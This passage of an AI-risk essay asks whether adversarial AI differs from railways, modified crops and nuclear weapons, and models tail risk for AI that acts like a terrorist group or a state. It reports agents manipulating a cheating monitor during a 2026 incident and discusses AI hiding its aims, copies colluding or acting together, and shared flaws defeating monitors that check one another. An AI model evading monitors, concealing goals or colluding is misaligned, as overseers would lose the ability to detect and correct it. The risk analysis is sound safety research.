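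The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious. OpenAI's agents studied how to manipulate the system that might catch them cheating. They were responding to a defence, which makes them adversaries in the sense used here. But they had no known aim beyond the test result, and an agent with only that aim has little reason to keep resisting people once the test is over. Carlsmith's argument depends on agents having aims that last.

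Better evidence would come from following the same model across unrelated tasks. A model that cheats on a coding test may simply have learned that cheating is rewarded. If it tried to gain the same kind of access or protect the same objective in many settings, a lasting aim would be a better explanation. Researchers would also need to know whether such behavior becomes more common in more capable models, allowing for the possibility that those models hide it better.

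### Railways, modified crops, nuclear weapons and AI

If adversarial behaviour is what makes AI different, it should separate AI from technologies that people once feared and now live with.

| Source of harm | Does it react to defences? | Who plans the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway accidents | No | Nobody |
| Pests that attack modified crops | Yes, by evolving resistance | Nobody |
| Nuclear weapons | The weapons do not, but governments do | Governments |
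| An AI agent with harmful goals | Yes | The agent |

Railways pass the test easily. In 1889 part of a crowded train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit another train, killing about 80 people. Parliament then made railway companies fit brakes that come on automatically if a train divides. The hazard did not adapt to the new brakes. In 1830 nobody knew how bad the worst railway accident could be, and someone could have argued against building railways on that ground alone.

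Genetically modified crops are harder to classify. Some contain a gene for a protein that kills insects, and insects can evolve resistance to it. The danger is more than a passive hazard because it changes in response to the defence. But evolution involves no planning. In the United States, regulators have required many farmers to plant ordinary crops near the modified ones, so that insects without resistance survive and breed with resistant insects. An opponent that could plan would see the purpose of this and try to get around it.

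A nuclear warhead is passive, but the governments that control warheads act as adversaries. They hide their missiles, build more in response to their rivals and plan around each other's defences. Yet no nuclear war has occurred since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Deterrence may be part of the reason, because leaders want to survive and usually know who could strike back. The record is also short. Even at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 46%.

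Adversarial behaviour therefore distinguishes AI with harmful goals from railways, and largely from modified crops, but not from nuclear weapons. Unlike all three, AI could do the planning itself. The distinction applies only to some of the dangers from AI. A medical AI that misreads scans is closer to a railway with faulty signals, and a person who uses AI to attack a power grid is closer to a government with a weapon.

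### The price of the distinction

Defenders who answer the critics by treating AI as an adversary have to prove more than that nobody knows how bad the worst case could be, which is the only premise an argument from ignorance needs. They also have to show that developers will build systems whose goals lead them to resist control, and uncertainty about the shape of the tail is not evidence for that causal claim.

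The effect on the estimated risk is easy to calculate. If p is the probability that a system turns out to be an adversary, the chance of harm greater than x is

P(X > x) = p · P(X > x if adversary) + (1 − p) · P(X > x if passive)

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.7 for an adversary and 1.4 for a passive fault, with the same threshold. If p is 1%, the adversary accounts for more than half of the risk of losses above about 700 times the threshold. If p is 0.1%, it does so only for losses above about 19,000 times the threshold. Even a small p is enough to make adversaries the main source of the most extreme losses. But the risk from adversaries is proportional to p, so someone who thinks p is 0.1% should expect a tenth as many extreme losses from them as someone who thinks it is 1%.

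The 0.7 is also an assumption. Terrorism has a thinner tail than earthquakes, although people who treat AI as an adversary often assume that adversaries have heavier tails. Evidence that an AI has harmful goals would raise *p* without showing what *a* is.

### A hunted group or a state at war

The best guess for *a* depends on which human adversary an AI would resemble. The estimate is about 1.4 for terrorist attacks and 0.5 to 0.7 for wars. An event is a single attack in the first case and a whole war in the second, but terrorists and states also differ in their resources and in whether anyone can stop them.

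An AI that had just begun to act against its developers would be more like a terrorist group. It would have few resources, and people could shut it down if they discovered it. The obstacles Carlsmith lists, such as the need for secrecy, apply at this stage. If the system acquired enough money, computing power and human support, it could stop hiding, which Carlsmith thinks might eventually happen. It would then be more like a state, which can mobilize resources openly and faces no police.

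In the planning-time model of terrorism, a lower risk of discovery makes the tail heavier. Suppose a is 1.4 until a system can do 100 times the threshold damage. Beyond that point it becomes harder to stop, and a drops to 0.5. The chance of exceeding 10,000 times the threshold is then

100^(−1.4) × 100^(−0.5) ≈ 1 in 6,300

If a were 1.4 throughout, the figure would be about 1 in 400,000. A record of only smaller incidents would show the same a of 1.4 in both cases.

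Rebels in a civil war are an intermediate case, because they have often escaped the police but still depend mainly on the resources of one country. An AI that relies on other people's data centres and electricity would be in a similar position. It would become more like a state only as it gained control of its supplies or of the people who provide them.

### Many copies of one model

Large terrorist plots are hard to keep secret because each new member may talk. Copies of a single AI model might not have this problem, because if they shared a goal, none would have a motive to inform on the others. Carlsmith also expects copies to coordinate much better than human groups. But investigators who caught one copy could run and study it as often as they liked, and much of what they learned would apply to the other copies.

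80,000 Hours imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers descended from one system that had concealed its aims. Suppose there are 100 million copies of such a system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm on any day. An average of 100 copies then do harm each day, whether or not they act independently. If they do act independently, the daily number rarely goes above 130. If all the copies do harm together or not at all, nothing happens on most days, but about once in 2,700 years all 100 million do harm at once.

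A flaw that some unusual event triggers in every copy would have the same effect without any intent, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers at once. Intent would make this worse because the copies could choose when to act. They could behave well until they expected to succeed, so years of safe operation would be less reassuring than for a machine with random faults.

Shared flaws also weaken the plan to use AI systems to check one another. Suppose three models review every important action, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a flaw all three share, then all three will miss about 1 dangerous action in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if their mistakes were independent. Models from different companies should share fewer flaws than copies of one model, but they may still have learned from much of the same text. Arbital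 raises the further problem that systems meant to oppose each other might find ways to cooperate.

The copies would not necessarily act together. Carlsmith allows for systems that seek power only in some situations, and copies doing different work would meet those situations at different times. The first few failures would then happen separately, giving people a chance to react. Because the copies are the same model, developers could correct all of them with one update, which is impossible with a terrorist movement or an army.
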